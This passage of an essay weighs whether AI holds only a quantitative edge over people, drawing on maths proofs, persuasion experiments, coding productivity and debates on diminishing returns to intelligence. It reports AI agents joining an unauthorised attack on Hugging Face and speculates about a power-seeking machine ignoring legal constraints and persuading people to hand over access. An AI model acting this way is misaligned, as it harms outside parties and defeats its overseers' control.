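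A proof can be hard to follow because its ideas are too difficult for people or because its author has explained them badly. Bloom's experience with lattices suggests that bad explanation is part of the problem. If mathematicians turn most of these proofs into readable papers within a few years, that would support Deutsch's view that people can understand anything once somebody explains it. If experts still can't understand the proofs after getting good explanations and plenty of time, his view would look much weaker.

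The amount of text also makes the work hard to check. If checking one manuscript took an expert two weeks, the October release would take one person nearly 28 years. A hundred experts could finish in a little over three months, but by then the model might have written several hundred more manuscripts. This advantage is quantitative, but it could still leave people permanently behind.

People may already be overlooking important results. A long OpenAI paper of 24 November, about how fast computers can multiply tables of numbers, seems to contain a second discovery that OpenAI never mentioned. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it. The discovery concerns how many basic logical operations a computer needs to check whether a list contains duplicates. Nobody has confirmed the proof, and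 Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had realised the paper contained it.

### Work that people had already done

Reports of AI discoveries often leave out how much people had done beforehand. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. (Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things.) But a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, the model started from years of human work. Its contribution might still have been important, but we can't judge how large it was from the announcement alone.

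The Navier-Stokes proof has a similar history. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 AI agents to find it. Scientific American reports that the method came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted their approach. OpenAI denied this.

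The Yang-Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the machine's advantage here was quantitative, because it did what a larger group of excellent mathematicians could have done. Witten guesses that the other part of the problem is still far from a solution because nobody has laid similar groundwork for it.

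Because these results build on other people's work, they are weak evidence of a qualitative advantage, meaning the ability to solve what people can't solve at all. Building on earlier work doesn't make the machine less impressive, since every human mathematician does it too. Better evidence of such an advantage would be a solution to a problem on which people had made no progress, by a method with no obvious human source.

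### Persuasion, software and agents

Persuasion matters more than mathematics for power over people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments on what makes AI persuasive, with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual. The most effective methods worked by giving people a lot of information, but they also made the models less accurate.

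So the machines did not seem to need deep insight into their listeners. They could produce many claims instantly. This is a large quantitative advantage, and it grows with scale because one company can run a million conversations at once. A canvasser who spoke to 40 people a day, 250 days a year, would need a century to have that many. But listeners understood what the machines told them and could reject it, so the experiments don't show that people are defenceless.

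According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law, which showed how much a thousandfold increase in thinking speed could achieve, gives a rough idea of why. Suppose that coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before. If the output of finished software becomes 1.3 times as large, the share *f* of the work that isn't coding must satisfy

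1 / (f + (1 − f)/2.8) = 1.3

which gives *f* = 0.64. By this reckoning, even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only about 56 percent. The estimate is crude, because more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding, and some of the extra code may be of little use.

AI systems have also acted together without permission. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

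### Do the returns to intelligence fall?

The economist Noah Smith has written about both the power of AI and its limited effects. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) recalls that his pet rabbit once bit him and notes that a tiger would have killed him. He writes that people keep pets weaker than themselves, and that until now nothing on Earth has been more intelligent than people. He concludes that with AI we will spend the rest of our lives "sleeping next to a tiger".

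That was in February. Soon after the Jacobian result, he wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that machines more intelligent than people had certainly arrived but the world looked much the same. People were still commuting to the same jobs, productivity was growing fairly well but not amazingly, and AI had not significantly disrupted employment.

One explanation is that intelligence has diminishing returns. François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that surroundings limit what a brain can do, added a different argument in March 2026, describing intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit. Improving it is like making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. For example, if people already learned 80 percent of what their evidence could teach them, a perfect reasoner would learn only a quarter more from it. Chollet grants that machines will be faster and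 have better memories, but he thinks people can get much of the same benefit from their tools.

The Jacobian conjecture is a problem for this view, at least in mathematics. People had all the evidence they needed, since anyone could write down polynomials, but they still missed a three-line answer for most of a century. Human mathematicians were evidently some way from making the best possible use of the evidence they had.

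Chollet's argument is stronger where the evidence is poor. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, think many tasks contain error that no amount of intelligence can remove, and that people are already close to this limit. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple tools.

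A common way of scoring forecasts shows what they mean. A forecaster gives an event a probability *q*. The penalty is the square of the difference between *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the best available evidence makes the true chance *p*, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster's skill. Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning and a good human forecaster says 60 percent. The forecaster's average penalty is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would score 0.21, which is barely better.

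But a machine that collected more evidence could change *p* itself. If it read millions of public messages and learned that the chance was 95 percent, the unavoidable part of the penalty would fall from 0.21 to about 0.05. Clifford Sosin, another writer quoted on Noahpinion, objects that reasoning doesn't produce new facts, which have to come from contact with the world. That is true, but a machine can run experiments and read instruments, and a better reasoner may choose more informative experiments.

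A tiny advantage can also matter if it applies often enough. Someone with a 51 percent chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets. Smith points out that the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, whereas a company can run more AI agents by building more data centres. So even if no individual machine ever got far ahead of people, a great many of them together might.

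### Bottlenecks

Ruxandra Teslo, whom Noahpinion also quotes, blames the slow effects on governance and other obstacles. On this view, extra intelligence is valuable, but steps such as drug trials and official approval delay much of its benefit.

Falling returns and bottlenecks can produce the same disappointing statistics. For example, AI might suggest ten times as many drugs while the number reaching patients stays the same. Faster trials will help a great deal if the new suggestions are better than the old ones and regulators can't test them all, but they won't help much if the new suggestions are no better.

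Bottlenecks also differ in how much they would slow a hostile machine. Patients take months to respond to a treatment however clever their doctor is, but needing an official's signature only restrains someone who wants to act legally. A machine trying to seize power could ignore many of the constraints that slow down an honest company, though it would still have to build things and wait for physical processes.

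### Technology and control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue, much as Chapman does, that human power grew through knowledge and tools rather than biology. They reject the idea that intelligence itself makes humans powerful, and therefore distinguish what an AI system can do from its power to change its surroundings. That power depends on the tools, money and permissions people give it.

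They recommend controlling AI much as engineers control other dangerous technology, by monitoring systems, limiting their access and making sure they fail safely. They also expect AI's effects to spread over decades, as those of electric motors did in factories. At first, owners often just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came some forty years later, after owners had rearranged whole factories around small motors.

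Their argument resembles the evidence from the Spanish conquests, where the two sides had unequal tools and equal brains. The argument is weaker if intelligence helps a machine acquire tools and permissions that nobody meant to give it. The July attack shows that limits on what agents may do don't always hold. A machine might also persuade someone with access to share it.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment doesn't quite test this, because many people are glad to give to charity even though it costs them money. A fairer test would be whether an AI could succeed more often than a skilled human fraudster at getting bank clerks to break a rule they knew was important.

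### Uneven and very new

The simplest reply is that today's systems still have serious weaknesses and that people have had little time to use them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports the mathematician Daniel Litt's view of an earlier contest that set several models research problems. Together they solved perhaps eight, but they also produced thousands of pages of garbage. They would overstate a known result, or make a crucial mistake that was hard to find in a long calculation. An assistant like that can be useful to an expert who checks everything, but it's risky to let it run a hospital or a company alone.

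Hector Zenil's team at King's College London found a different kind of weakness when it tested how well language models find the rule behind a sequence and use it to predict what comes next. Zenil said in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that some newer versions did worse than older ones, and he suspects that companies tune their models to do well on tests designed for humans. His results came out before Astra, so they may not describe the latest systems.

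These weaknesses fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence. A job that needs ten abilities can fail because of the worst one. If a system is 99 percent reliable at nine of them and 50 percent reliable at the tenth, it succeeds at all ten only about 46 percent of the time. Raising the tenth to 99 percent would nearly double its success rate, to 90 percent. On this view, the effects of AI could stay small for years and then grow quickly once the last weaknesses were gone.

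### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, and each may be right about some fields. But they lead to different expectations as AI systems improve.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling returns | Large gains in mathematics and coding, but small ones in politics and strategy, even with full access to data | AI that clearly beats the best human teams at forecasting politics from the same evidence |
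| Bottlenecks | Sudden gains wherever people speed up testing, approval or adoption | Fields that remove their delays but gain no more than others |
| Technology and control | Influence that depends on the tools and permissions people provide | Systems that repeatedly gain lasting influence beyond what people allowed |
| Uneven and new | Effects that broaden as weaknesses disappear and firms reorganise | Many years of reliable systems with little effect outside a few fields |

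The evidence from mathematics fits all four explanations. Proofs are easy to check, need few permissions and don't require waiting for results from patients, so each explanation predicts that AI will do best in mathematics. The software figures don't show which explanation is right either. Releases may have lagged behind coding because the extra code was worth little, because people took time to test it, or because firms had not yet changed how they worked.

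The persuasion results are more informative because persuasion is a social task with noisy outcomes. If Chollet's picture of a nearly perfect ball is right, we would expect experts to be close to the limit already. A threefold advantage in raising money suggests they weren't. But a single preprint is weak evidence, and a machine that persuades people to donate may do no better than a human negotiator in a long dispute between governments.

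Economic statistics are also a poor test of power over people. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power between countries in 1945 without noticeably raising productivity. Growth figures mainly reflect how people have chosen to use AI systems, whereas the species analogy is about what a machine could do if it no longer depended on those choices.
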